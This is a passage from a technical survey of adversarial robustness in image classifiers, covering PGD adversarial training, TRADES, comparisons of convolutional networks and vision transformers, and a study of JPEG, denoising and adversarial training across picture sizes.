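Here N is the number of training pictures, and δᵢ is the perturbation of picture i, whose size may not exceed the budget ε, for example 8/255 in the l∞ norm. The maximisation is the attacker's problem and the minimisation is the developer's. If the worst-case loss were close to zero on every picture, no perturbation within the budget could fool the network on any of them. In practice, the developer approximates the maximum with PGD:

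1. Take a batch of labelled training pictures.
2. Move each picture to a random point within the budget, then run several PGD steps against the network's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed pictures, using the original labels.
4. Update the weights to reduce that loss, and go on to the next batch.

Each update to the model changes which perturbations work, so a fixed set of adversarial examples would soon be out of date and the attack has to run again for every batch.

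The weight update treats the perturbation as a constant, although the perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack finds its true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports results for a wide ResNet adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with seven PGD steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The model classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD.

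The method can fail if the training attack is too weak. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on single-step attacks with a large budget learned to handle that narrow set of perturbations and had no robustness to PGD. With smaller budgets, one step comes close to what PGD finds. On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, developers often use only one to three steps. The method can also fail if the network is too small. Some small networks that learned well from clean pictures predicted the same class for every picture when trained against PGD.

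### What TRADES trades

A popular variant, TRADES, comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error R_nat is the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error R_bdy is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can push across a decision boundary.

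Reducing natural error can increase robust error. In a toy example, Zhang and colleagues divide a line into segments of length ε and give neighbouring segments opposite labels. A classifier that follows the labels perfectly has no natural error, but an attacker with budget ε can always reach a neighbouring segment, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. The example shows that a trade-off can be unavoidable, but not that the losses measured on photographs are, because changing the pixels of a dog photograph by a few grey levels does not turn it into a photograph of a cat.

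TRADES gives each kind of error its own term in the loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)\right]$$

The cross-entropy loss L rewards correct answers on clean pictures. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the predicted probabilities move under attack, and is zero if they do not move. It does not use the label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled pictures. The weight β sets how much stability matters relative to accuracy. (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ.)

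Suppose a network with only two classes gives the right class a probability of 0.9 on a clean picture and 0.5 on the attacked one. The cross-entropy term is 0.11, and the KL term, which measures the change in prediction, is 0.37. The total is 0.47 with β = 1 and 2.31 with β = 6, where nearly all of it comes from the KL term. Training then mainly keeps predictions steady, even where this lowers accuracy on clean pictures.

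Zhang and colleagues measured the effect with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using 20 steps of PGD and a budget of about 8/255:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising β brings diminishing returns. Going from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4, while going from 3 to 5 raised robust accuracy by one point and lowered clean accuracy by two. On a larger network, TRADES with β = 6 reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues under the same attack.

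Both methods take much more computation than ordinary training. Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, which is about as much work as one ordinary weight update. With ten steps per picture plus the weight update itself, training takes about eleven times as much work. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe adversarial training as typically more than ten times slower.

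### Undefended networks

Early comparisons of convolutional networks and transformers mostly used networks without adversarial training, and their results conflicted. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) concluded that transformers were more robust. It attributes this to transformers learning fewer low-level features, such as fine edges and textures, which makes them less sensitive to high-frequency perturbations. It also reports that adding convolutional blocks to a transformer reduced its robustness.

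Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) argued in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that such comparisons were unfair. The comparisons often set ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, against ViT-B, with about 86 million, and the networks had also been trained on different data, for different lengths of time and with different augmentation (random changes to the training pictures). Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters, after training each for 100 epochs (passes through ImageNet). ResNet-50 reached a clean accuracy of 76.9% and DeiT-S reached 76.8%.

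The transformer had a small lead over the ResNet, but only against perturbations far smaller than those in the usual tests. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level, the transformer kept 22.1% accuracy and the ResNet 17.8%. At the standard budget of 4/255, both had 0%.

Even that lead may not come from the architecture, because DeiT-S was still trained with a different optimiser and stronger augmentation. The effect of augmentation is clearest in another test by Bai and colleagues, where the transformer's 28-point advantage came from its training recipe. The attacker pasted four textured patches over at most 10% of the picture, and DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy while ResNet-50 kept only 19.7%. Training the ResNet with CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another, raised its accuracy to 49.1%, and adding random distortions raised it to 52.4%.

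Larger networks are also more robust, at least to visible changes. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 networks on geometric masks, image corruptions, artistic renditions and similar changes, with no limit on ε. Attack success fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters and by about 3 for each tenfold increase in training data. At that rate, attack success would be about 7 points lower on ViT-B than on ResNet-50 from its larger size alone. This estimate is rough because the larger networks also tended to have more training data, and none of the attacks was PGD.

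*Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (2021) reports that replacing a small transformer's linear patch layer with convolutions improved its robustness, the opposite of the earlier result. The main evidence comes from a single-step attack, which is too weak a test to settle whether convolution helps.

### The same comparison after adversarial training

Bai and colleagues then trained both networks adversarially, using one attack step and perturbations of up to 4/255. The transformer reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 26.4% for the ResNet. They then switched the ResNet's activation function, the operation applied to each number between layers, from the usual ReLU to GELU, which transformers use. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and has a kink there, while GELU is a smooth curve. With GELU the ResNet also reached 35.5%, and its clean accuracy was 67.4%, slightly above the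 transformer's 66.5%. Bai and colleagues attribute the gain to smoother gradients, which make adversarial training more effective.

The activation function may not be the whole explanation. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) list an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with 34.9% accuracy under AutoAttack in *EasyRobust*, a software toolkit for robust vision, and mention no change of activation function. Bai and colleagues' low starting figure therefore understates what a ResNet can do, possibly in part because of their single-step training.

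Transformers were also sensitive to the training recipe. With its usual strong augmentation, DeiT-S reached only about 4% accuracy against a five-step PGD attack, because the combination of augmentation and attack made the images too hard to learn from. Bai and colleagues raised this to 44% by increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs. Training the transformer with a standard ResNet recipe was stable but lowered clean accuracy by 6.6 points and robust accuracy by 8.4 points.

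Edoardo Debenedetti, Vikash Sehwag and Prateek Mittal studied the problem of excessive augmentation further in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2023), and recommended light augmentation. Mao and colleagues list two of the resulting networks, both XCiT transformers, with 41.8% and 45.2% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Singh, Croce and Hein, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), reached the opposite conclusion about augmentation. They found that heavy augmentation helped, especially with longer training, when they started from strong pretrained weights instead of random ones. The two recommendations are compatible if the difficulty lies in learning to recognise objects and resist attacks at the same time. A pretrained network can already recognise objects, so it can cope with harder training images.

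Singh and colleagues also replaced the networks' first layer with a convolutional stem, a series of small convolutional layers that reduces the image gradually. A standard vision transformer reduces each 16×16 patch to one vector in a single step. The stem raised the robust accuracy of ViT-S, a transformer of the same size as DeiT-S, from 44.0% to 48.1%. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers, gained only 0.9 points and reached 49.5%. The stem helped more against attacks not seen in training. Against l2-norm attacks, the robust accuracy of ViT-S rose from 37.5% to 50.4%.

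These results come from adversarially trained networks, so they don't contradict the finding that convolution harmed undefended ones. Convolution may make fine detail easier to learn, and adversarial training may keep the network from using that detail in a fragile way, but none of these experiments tests this explanation directly.

Published results for this one size of transformer, all at 4/255 on ImageNet, show how much the recipe matters:

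| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, 100 epochs, one attack step | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| Mao and colleagues, 300 epochs | 66.4% | 39.2% |
| Singh and colleagues, strong initialisation and heavy augmentation | 69.2% | 44.0% |
| Singh and colleagues, the same with a convolutional stem | 72.5% | 48.1% |

The first three rows use essentially the same architecture but differ by 8.5 points. A comparison between a convolutional network and a transformer is therefore weak evidence about architecture unless each was trained with a recipe that suited it.

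### The cost in clean accuracy

RobustBench lists clean and robust accuracy for each network, but not how accurate the network would have been with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds a comparison with ordinary training for all 186 adversarially trained networks on the leaderboard. The last column below compares each network's clean accuracy with that of the same or a similar architecture after ordinary training.

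| Dataset and budget | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, l∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet, l∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, which are harder to tell apart. The ImageNet figure is the most reliable, because Bunzel found an exact architectural match for all 30 networks, while most matches on the CIFAR datasets are approximate. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 shrinks to 14.0 points and the two CIFAR-10 losses grow slightly, to 7.9 and 4.0.

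Even the ImageNet figure could be too low, because for many architectures Bunzel used the accuracy from the original training recipe, and newer recipes give higher accuracy without adversarial training. The individual results behind the average range from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4.

The averages also do not describe the best current networks, because they include entries from as far back as 2018. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of new entries rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. Bunzel's most robust ImageNet network has 78.8% clean accuracy, which is 12.2 points below the best ordinary classifier. Part of this gap comes from differences in architecture and training data.

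### The most robust networks

The highest robust accuracy Bunzel reports on ImageNet is 62.1%, achieved by a Swin-L. Swin is a transformer that computes attention within local windows instead of across the whole image. The model also uses MeanSparse, a step added after training that suppresses small deviations of internal features from their average values.

For a comparison with the best convolutional networks, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give results for four adversarially trained networks on the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures:

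| Network | Type | Parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 45 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B | Transformer | 87 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 198 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 197 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are almost equal in size and were trained similarly, with 300 epochs, three attack steps and strong augmentation. Swin-L, the transformer, leads by 2.2 points, or 22 images, so a different sample could shrink or reverse the lead. ResNet-101 is much smaller and had shorter, simpler training, so its low score is not good evidence against convolution.

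The top CIFAR-10 entry in Bunzel's data is a convolutional network, a WideResNet-94-16 (a ResNet with very wide layers), again with MeanSparse. It has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy at 8/255. The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024, and it lacks a strong transformer result from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), by Wu, Song and colleagues. Their ViT-L/2, which cuts the 32×32 images into 2×2 patches, reached 95.8% clean accuracy, about two points above the WideResNet, and 75.0% robust accuracy, 0.3 points below it.

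The title of Wu and colleagues' paper refers to an earlier WideResNet with 71.1% robust accuracy, and most of their lead over it came from longer training. After 2,000 epochs, ViT-L/2 reached 72.2% and the smaller ViT-B/2 reached 71.3%. The 75.0% result took 10,000 epochs. They did not train a WideResNet for that long, so part of the transformer's advantage may come from extra computing time.

The transformer also needed far more images than CIFAR-10 contains, so Wu and colleagues added 50 million synthetic ones from a diffusion model. When they trained ViT-B/2 on the original images alone, its accuracy was 56.9% against 40 steps of PGD and 77.2% on clean images. When synthetic images made up 90% of the training data, these figures rose to 73.8% and 94.4%. The optimiser also mattered. With SGD, the usual choice for ResNets, clean accuracy was only 75.1%. Raising β in TRADES from 3 to 6 lowered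 both clean and robust accuracy.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 can still improve, but perhaps not to 100%. Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier work in which it levelled off near 90% as networks and datasets grew, partly because some of the attacked images also fooled people.

### Fine-tuning forty pretrained backbones

Few developers can afford to train a robust network from scratch, and many have only a few thousand labelled pictures. They can instead adversarially fine-tune a pretrained backbone, the part of a network that turns a picture into features. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports the broadest comparison of ways to do this. It covers 40 backbones with 5 million to 90 million parameters, and six datasets: general objects, aircraft, flowers, pets, cars and satellite images. The training sets have about 1,000 to 7,000 pictures each.

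For each backbone and dataset, the researchers used plain adversarial training and TRADES with β = 1. They combined each loss with three protocols: updating all weights for 50 epochs, all weights for 5 epochs, or only a final linear layer for 50 epochs. The resulting 40 × 6 × 2 × 3 = 1,440 configurations all used ten attack steps and an l∞ budget of 4/255 in training. The final runs took about one year of computing time on a single graphics processor, and earlier trials took about six more years.

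The researchers tested each network on clean pictures, on common corruptions such as blur and snow, and on attacks in the l∞, l2 and l1 norms (the l1 norm adds up the absolute changes). This gives 7,200 measurements. Their sum score adds up a configuration's accuracy over the six datasets and five conditions, so the maximum is 30. Dividing it by 30 gives an average accuracy, which is not robust accuracy because it includes clean and corrupted pictures. The attacks seem to have been weaker than a standard AutoAttack test, because the appendix describes rotating through the four attacks from one picture to the next instead of running all of them on every picture.

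These are average accuracies for some of the backbones with TRADES:

| Backbone and pretraining | Type | All weights, 50 epochs | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, labelled pictures | Convolutional | 66% | 24% |
| ConvNeXt-B, CLIP | Convolutional | 65% | 25% |
| CoAtNet-2, labelled pictures | Hybrid | 63% | 17% |
| Swin-B, labelled pictures | Transformer | 60% | 27% |
| DeiT-S, adversarial training | Transformer | 44% | 23% |
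| ViT-B, CLIP | Transformer | 43% | 22% |
| ViT-B, labelled pictures | Transformer | 42% | 14% |

The best configuration overall was a ConvNeXt-B pretrained on the 22,000-class version of ImageNet, and a convolutional network came first on each of the six datasets. But the top convolutional networks were all ConvNeXts, so the results support that modern design more than convolution in general. A ResNet-50 with ordinary pretraining averaged only 30%, and EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, came last with 12%.

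Some hybrids, which combine convolution with attention, also did well. Two versions of CoAtNet-2 came second and third when the researchers ranked the configurations in each condition and added up the ranks. CoaT-tiny, a hybrid with under 10 million parameters, averaged 53%, more than the much larger ViT-B. Another small hybrid, MobileViT, reached only 19%.

Convolutional networks do not appear to keep their lead at the largest scales. The study covers models only up to 90 million parameters. At about 200 million, Swin-L is slightly ahead of ConvNeXt-L on ImageNet. In 2024, Zeyu Wang and colleagues adversarially trained a plain vision transformer with about a billion parameters on a web-scale image dataset, and reported beating the previous ImageNet record for l∞ robustness by 11.4 points. The result shows what a transformer can achieve with enough data, but it is not a controlled comparison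 with a convolutional network. For a few thousand training images and a backbone of ordinary size, ConvNeXt remains the better-supported choice.

The choice of loss also made a large difference. The top ten models were all trained with TRADES, and the top-ranked ConvNeXt-B scored 66% with it but 53% with plain adversarial training. Convolutional and hybrid networks gained most from TRADES, while transformers did about equally well with either loss on average.

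For backbones already trained adversarially, the study suggests switching to a different loss for fine-tuning, because this gave the best result on five of six datasets. However, all of those backbones had used plain adversarial training, so switching meant using TRADES, which did better in general.

### Why training only the last layer does so little

Updating only the last layer is tempting because it leaves few weights to train. The best average accuracy with this protocol was 30%, compared with 66% for updating all weights for 50 epochs and 26% for updating all weights for 5. (The study's text describes the full protocol as 53% and 61% "higher" than the cheaper ones. In fact, those figures are roughly how far the cheaper ones fall short of it.)

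A frozen backbone g turns the picture x into features g(x), and the last layer gives each class k the score w_k·g(x) + b_k. An attack that changes x to x′ changes the lead of the correct class y over a rival class k by

$$(w_y - w_k)\cdot\big(g(x') - g(x)\big)$$

Adversarial training of only the last layer can change the weights w but not the shift in the features, g(x′) − g(x). Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a small change to the pixels can move it by 1.5. An attacker can then turn a cat's +1 into −0.5. Reducing the feature's weight does not help, because it shrinks the difference between cats and dogs by the same proportion as the effect of the attack. The last layer can rely more on features that the attacker cannot move as far, but only if the backbone provides them. Training all the weights can reduce the shift.

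If this explanation is right, last-layer training should work better on backbones whose features are already robust. The evidence is mixed. The highest average accuracy, 30%, came from using the plain loss on a DeiT-S that had already been adversarially trained, but the next three results came from ordinarily pretrained backbones. The study calls robust pretraining the clear winner when computing power is limited, but this conclusion relies on a rank-based score that is a poor guide to last-layer training. An EfficientNet-B0 with an average accuracy of 3% ranks ninth out of 80 by that score.

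Two large backbones with earlier adversarial training also did very badly when frozen, with ConvNeXt-B reaching 11% and ViT-B 6%. Poor settings may explain this, because the researchers allowed 140 minutes of tuning per configuration and large networks complete fewer trials in that time. Fragile features are an unlikely cause.

Last-layer training is still useful for choosing a backbone. Its results with TRADES predicted which backbones would do well after full fine-tuning better than any other low-compute predictor did.

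Results for the CLIP-pretrained backbones depended heavily on both the architecture and the training protocol. These backbones are image encoders from open versions of CLIP, trained on about two billion captioned pictures, and the researchers added a new classifier rather than using them zero-shot. With all weights updated, the CLIP ConvNeXt-B averaged 65%, the second-highest overall, while the CLIP ViT-B averaged 43%. Additional training on labelled ImageNet pictures before the adversarial fine-tuning raised the ViT-B to 51% but lowered the ConvNeXt-B to 49%. With the encoder frozen, the two performed almost equally, averaging 25% and 22% with TRADES and about 13% each with plain adversarial training.

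## One experiment with all three defences on four networks

The results so far come from adversarial training alone. In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues published a test of adversarial training, JPEG compression and denoising on the same networks and pictures. They mainly wanted to know whether adversarial examples become easier to find as pictures get larger. They included the defences to see whether the answer also holds for defended networks, so they report many results for the defences but few details of their setup.

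### Sixteen networks for each task and picture size

The team used three image datasets. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 pictures from ten AI image generators, such as Midjourney and Firefly, and the classifier has to identify which generator made each one. The cues for this are weaker than the shape of a seed or the look of a dish. The team shrank every picture to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side and trained a separate network for each size.

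Three of the four architectures are convolutional: MobileNetV3-Small, which is designed for phones, EfficientNetV2-Small and ResNet-50. The team pretrained these on ImageNet and then fine-tuned them. The fourth is OpenAI's CLIP image encoder, a vision transformer. The team froze the encoder and trained a multilayer perceptron (a small network of fully connected layers) on top of it. Each architecture appears in four regimes, one without a defence and one with each of the three defences. With four sizes, this makes 64 networks per collection, or 192 in all.

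For JPEG and denoising, the team trained the networks on cleaned images and applied the same cleaning at test time. They do not give the JPEG quality setting or name the denoiser, for which they cite only a book chapter on convolutional denoisers. The missing JPEG setting matters because quality 20 and quality 90 remove very different perturbations, and the results hold for only one unknown setting.

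### An attack that stops at the first mistake

The team measure robustness by MSE90, the MSE within which PGD makes the network misclassify 90% of the pictures it originally classified correctly. They use the l2 version of PGD and stop it as soon as the network gives a wrong label. Its nominal budget is 1,000, but two pictures of 400×400 pixels can differ by at most √480,000 ≈ 693, so the budget never restricts the attack. In the evaluation, PGD can take up to 5,000 steps, with a step size tuned to keep the change small.

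The team used the same attack for adversarial training, with 200 steps of size 0.01. They fine-tuned the undefended network on a mixture of clean and attacked pictures. These attacked pictures had only just crossed into another class, whereas Mądry and colleagues train on the worst picture within a budget. Training on such minimal adversarial examples can still work well. In *Walking on the Edge* (2019), Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues did this with a small CIFAR-10 network, and the average l2 change that the strongest attack needed rose from 0.21 to about 0.7, roughly a tenfold increase in MSE.

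The step limit may have made training weaker on large pictures. If every step has length 0.01, 200 steps can move a picture by at most 2.0 in the l2 norm. That is an average of 4.6 grey levels for a picture 64 pixels wide but only 0.7 for one 400 pixels wide, because the same total is spread over 39 times as many values.

### The most robust network in each case

Adversarial training produced the most robust network in 11 of the 12 combinations of collection and picture size. The exception was attribution at 400 pixels, where CLIP with JPEG compression was the most robust. The figures in the last two columns are converted from the team's MSE90 values.

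| Task | Pixels per side | Most robust network | MSE90 | Average change in grey levels | l2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 64 | EfficientNet, adversarial training | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.6 | 2.9 |
| Seeds | 128 | ResNet-50, adversarial training | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Seeds | 256 | ResNet-50, adversarial training | 7.36 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Seeds | 400 | ResNet-50, adversarial training | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 | 4.6 |
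| Food | 64 | ResNet-50, adversarial training | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Food | 128 | ResNet-50, adversarial training | 1.49 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Food | 256 | ResNet-50, adversarial training | 8.65 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Food | 400 | ResNet-50, adversarial training | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| Attribution | 64 | MobileNet, adversarial training | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Attribution | 128 | MobileNet, adversarial training | 3.75 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 | 1.4 |
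| Attribution | 256 | EfficientNet, adversarial training | 6.48 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.65 | 1.1 |
| Attribution | 400 | CLIP, JPEG | 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.45 | 1.2 |

The win on attribution at 256 pixels is very narrow, since CLIP with JPEG reached 6.37 × 10⁻⁶. With about 1,700 test pictures, the gap could easily come from the choice of pictures.

An attacker who wants a particular wrong label has to change the picture more than one who will accept any wrong label. On these most robust networks, the MSE at which 90% of attacks succeeded was 2.2 to 3.9 times as high for targeted attacks as for untargeted ones, averaged over the possible target labels. For the hardest label it was 3.0 to 6.5 times as high. Because MSE squares the changes, even a factor of 6.5 means changing pixel values only about 2.5 times as much. The attack could succeed for every pair of true and target labels.

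The team rank the networks by MSE90 alone, so if a defence made a network more robust but less accurate, the lost accuracy would not lower its rank. They give clean accuracy only for the most robust networks.

### Larger pictures are easier to attack per pixel

As image size increases from 64 to 400 pixels, the MSE90 of the most robust network falls by a factor of 5.6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and 23 on attribution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the number of inputs grows. That conclusion depends on the measure. On Food-30, the l2 norm of the necessary change rises from 2.0 to 5.2 over the same range, so by that measure larger images are harder to attack.

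Both measures are correct, but they depend differently on picture size. If a picture and its perturbation are both enlarged by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels, the MSE stays the same, while the l2 norm grows in proportion to the side length, by a factor of 6.25 from 64 to 400 pixels. If the l2 norm stayed the same, the MSE would fall by a factor of 39. ResNet-50 on Food-30 is between these two cases. MSE is more useful for judging how visible an attack is, because it tracks the typical change to a pixel value. The l2 norm is misleading across sizes, and a fixed l2 budget becomes stricter for the attacker as pictures grow.

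The direction of the trend also agrees with an earlier theoretical result. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2019) proves that, for many standard architectures before training, the l1 norm of the loss gradient grows as √n, where n is the number of pixel values. Changing every value by ε raises the loss by about ε times that norm. The ε needed for a given rise therefore shrinks as 1/√n, and the MSE, which is ε², shrinks as 1/n. From 64 to 400 pixels a side, the MSE would fall by a factor of 39. Among the undefended networks on Food-30 and attribution, the measured factor ranges from 6.5 for CLIP on food to 132 for ResNet-50 on attribution, so training and the task evidently matter a great deal too.

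Another line of theory claims that high-dimensional geometry makes adversarial examples unavoidable. Shafahi and colleagues proved in 2019 that a picture is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within an MSE of γ with probability

$$P \ge 1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi n\gamma}}{2\pi\sqrt{n\gamma}}$$

where U is the highest probability density of the picture's class. If U stays bounded as n grows, this probability approaches 1 for any γ above zero. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested that condition by estimating the volume that each class occupies in the space of all possible pictures. They found that it shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λn), with λ averaging 0.80 for VegSeed at 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96. A class in so small a volume must have a density of at least e^(λn). With γ = 10⁻⁴, πγ is only 0.0003, which is far too small to offset λ. The bound then falls below zero and guarantees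 nothing about these pictures. The team therefore leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, from the data or from the networks.

CLIP's preprocessing resizes every picture to 224×224, so a larger network input cannot explain why the MSE90 of undefended CLIP still falls by a factor of 6.5 on Food-30 and 26 on attribution. One possible explanation is that the attack changes the picture before the resizing, which would give the attacker more values to change at 400 pixels. The larger originals also contain finer detail, at least up to 224 pixels, which could explain the fall instead. The team do not say whether the attack comes before or after the resizing, so their results cannot separate these explanations.

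### Adversarial training wins on convolutional networks but not on CLIP

The defences rank differently when compared within a single architecture. Each number below is the MSE90 with a defence divided by the MSE90 of the same architecture without one. A value below 1 means the defence made the network easier to fool. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not report these ratios, but their tables contain the values needed to calculate them.

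| Network | Defence | Food, 64 pixels | Food, 400 pixels | Attribution, 64 pixels | Attribution, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | JPEG | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| MobileNet | Denoising | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| MobileNet | Adversarial training | 3.8 | 7.4 | 9.5 | 2.6 |
| EfficientNet | JPEG | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| EfficientNet | Denoising | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| EfficientNet | Adversarial training | 3.4 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
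| ResNet-50 | JPEG | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Denoising | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial training | 23 | 33 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| CLIP | JPEG | 0.5 | 0.7 | 18 | 62 |
| CLIP | Denoising | 15 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| CLIP | Adversarial training | 1.6 | 2.2 | 20 | 20 |

Across both tasks and all four picture sizes, adversarial training was the best defence in 21 of 24 cases for the convolutional networks but in only 1 of 8 for CLIP. For CLIP, denoising was best on Food-30 at every size, and JPEG was best on attribution at every size except 64 pixels.

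The square root of each ratio gives the factor by which the average pixel change grows. For ResNet-50 on Food-30 at 64 pixels, adversarial training raised the change needed from 0.9 to 4.5 grey levels, while JPEG and denoising raised it only to 1.1. For CLIP, denoising raised it from 0.5 to 2.0 grey levels. This made CLIP with denoising the second most robust network on Food-30 at every size, after the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

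EfficientNet gained much less from adversarial training than ResNet-50 did, although the two are similar in size. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* also found that a ResNet-50 did better than an EfficientNet after adversarial fine-tuning, but that EfficientNet was an older and much smaller version. The difference may also come from training settings that suited ResNet-50 better.

Random variation between training runs may also explain some of the differences. The tables give one result for each network, with no repeated runs, and some results are erratic. On attribution, the MSE90 of the adversarially trained MobileNet fell by a factor of 24 between 256 and 400 pixels, but by a factor of only 1.9 between 64 and 128. The MSE90 of MobileNet with JPEG rose slightly between 64 and 128 pixels, while that of the undefended MobileNet fell by a factor of almost eight. A two- or threefold difference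 in a single case is therefore weak evidence. The pattern for ResNet-50 and CLIP on Food-30 is much stronger evidence because it is large and recurs at all four sizes.

### What the frozen encoder explains

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the CLIP encoder as frozen and do not mention unfreezing it for adversarial training. The training therefore probably changed only the perceptron on top, and changing the perceptron cannot reduce how far an attack moves the encoder's features. This would explain the small gains on Food-30, where adversarial training multiplied CLIP's MSE90 by only 1.6 to 2.2. Training only the last layer was similarly ineffective in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*.

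On attribution, however, adversarial training multiplied CLIP's MSE90 by 16 to 22, presumably with the same frozen encoder. At 64 pixels, the gains from JPEG, denoising and adversarial training were similar, at 18-fold, 16-fold and 20-fold. The three defences work in different ways, but each involves training a new perceptron. The undefended perceptron may have relied on unusually fragile features, in which case almost any change to its training could have helped. The team do not report results for the retrained perceptrons without the cleaning step, which would show whether retraining alone produced the gains.

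Denoising multiplied CLIP's MSE90 by between 15 and 18 across both tasks and all four sizes. A denoiser that let through a quarter of the perturbation's amplitude would give a factor of 16, so the consistent effect may come from how the denoiser and the encoder work together, regardless of the task. On Food-30, denoising multiplied the convolutional networks' MSE90 by at most 2.3. The team trained all of these networks' weights on denoised pictures, so the networks may have learned to respond more strongly to the fine detail the denoiser leaves. CLIP's frozen encoder could not adapt in this way. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it.

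The JPEG results only partly match the prediction, based on frequency measurements, that compression should help convolutional networks more than transformers. They match on Food-30, where JPEG usually helped MobileNet and ResNet-50 but made CLIP easier to fool at every size. On attribution, however, JPEG helped CLIP more than it helped any convolutional network, again at every size. This may be because compression destroys the faint traces of each generator and forces the perceptron to use coarser features, which are harder to alter with small changes.

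The team froze the only transformer in the experiment but fine-tuned all the convolutional networks, so these results don't show that transformers in general respond poorly to adversarial training. A fair comparison of architectures would need a transformer with all its weights updated.

### How close the attack comes to the smallest change

PGD with tiny steps finds a small adversarial change, but not necessarily the smallest. The attack follows the gradient until it crosses into another class, and the nearest point of that class may lie in a different direction. Newer attacks continue after the first success and move along the class boundary to find a point closer to the original picture.

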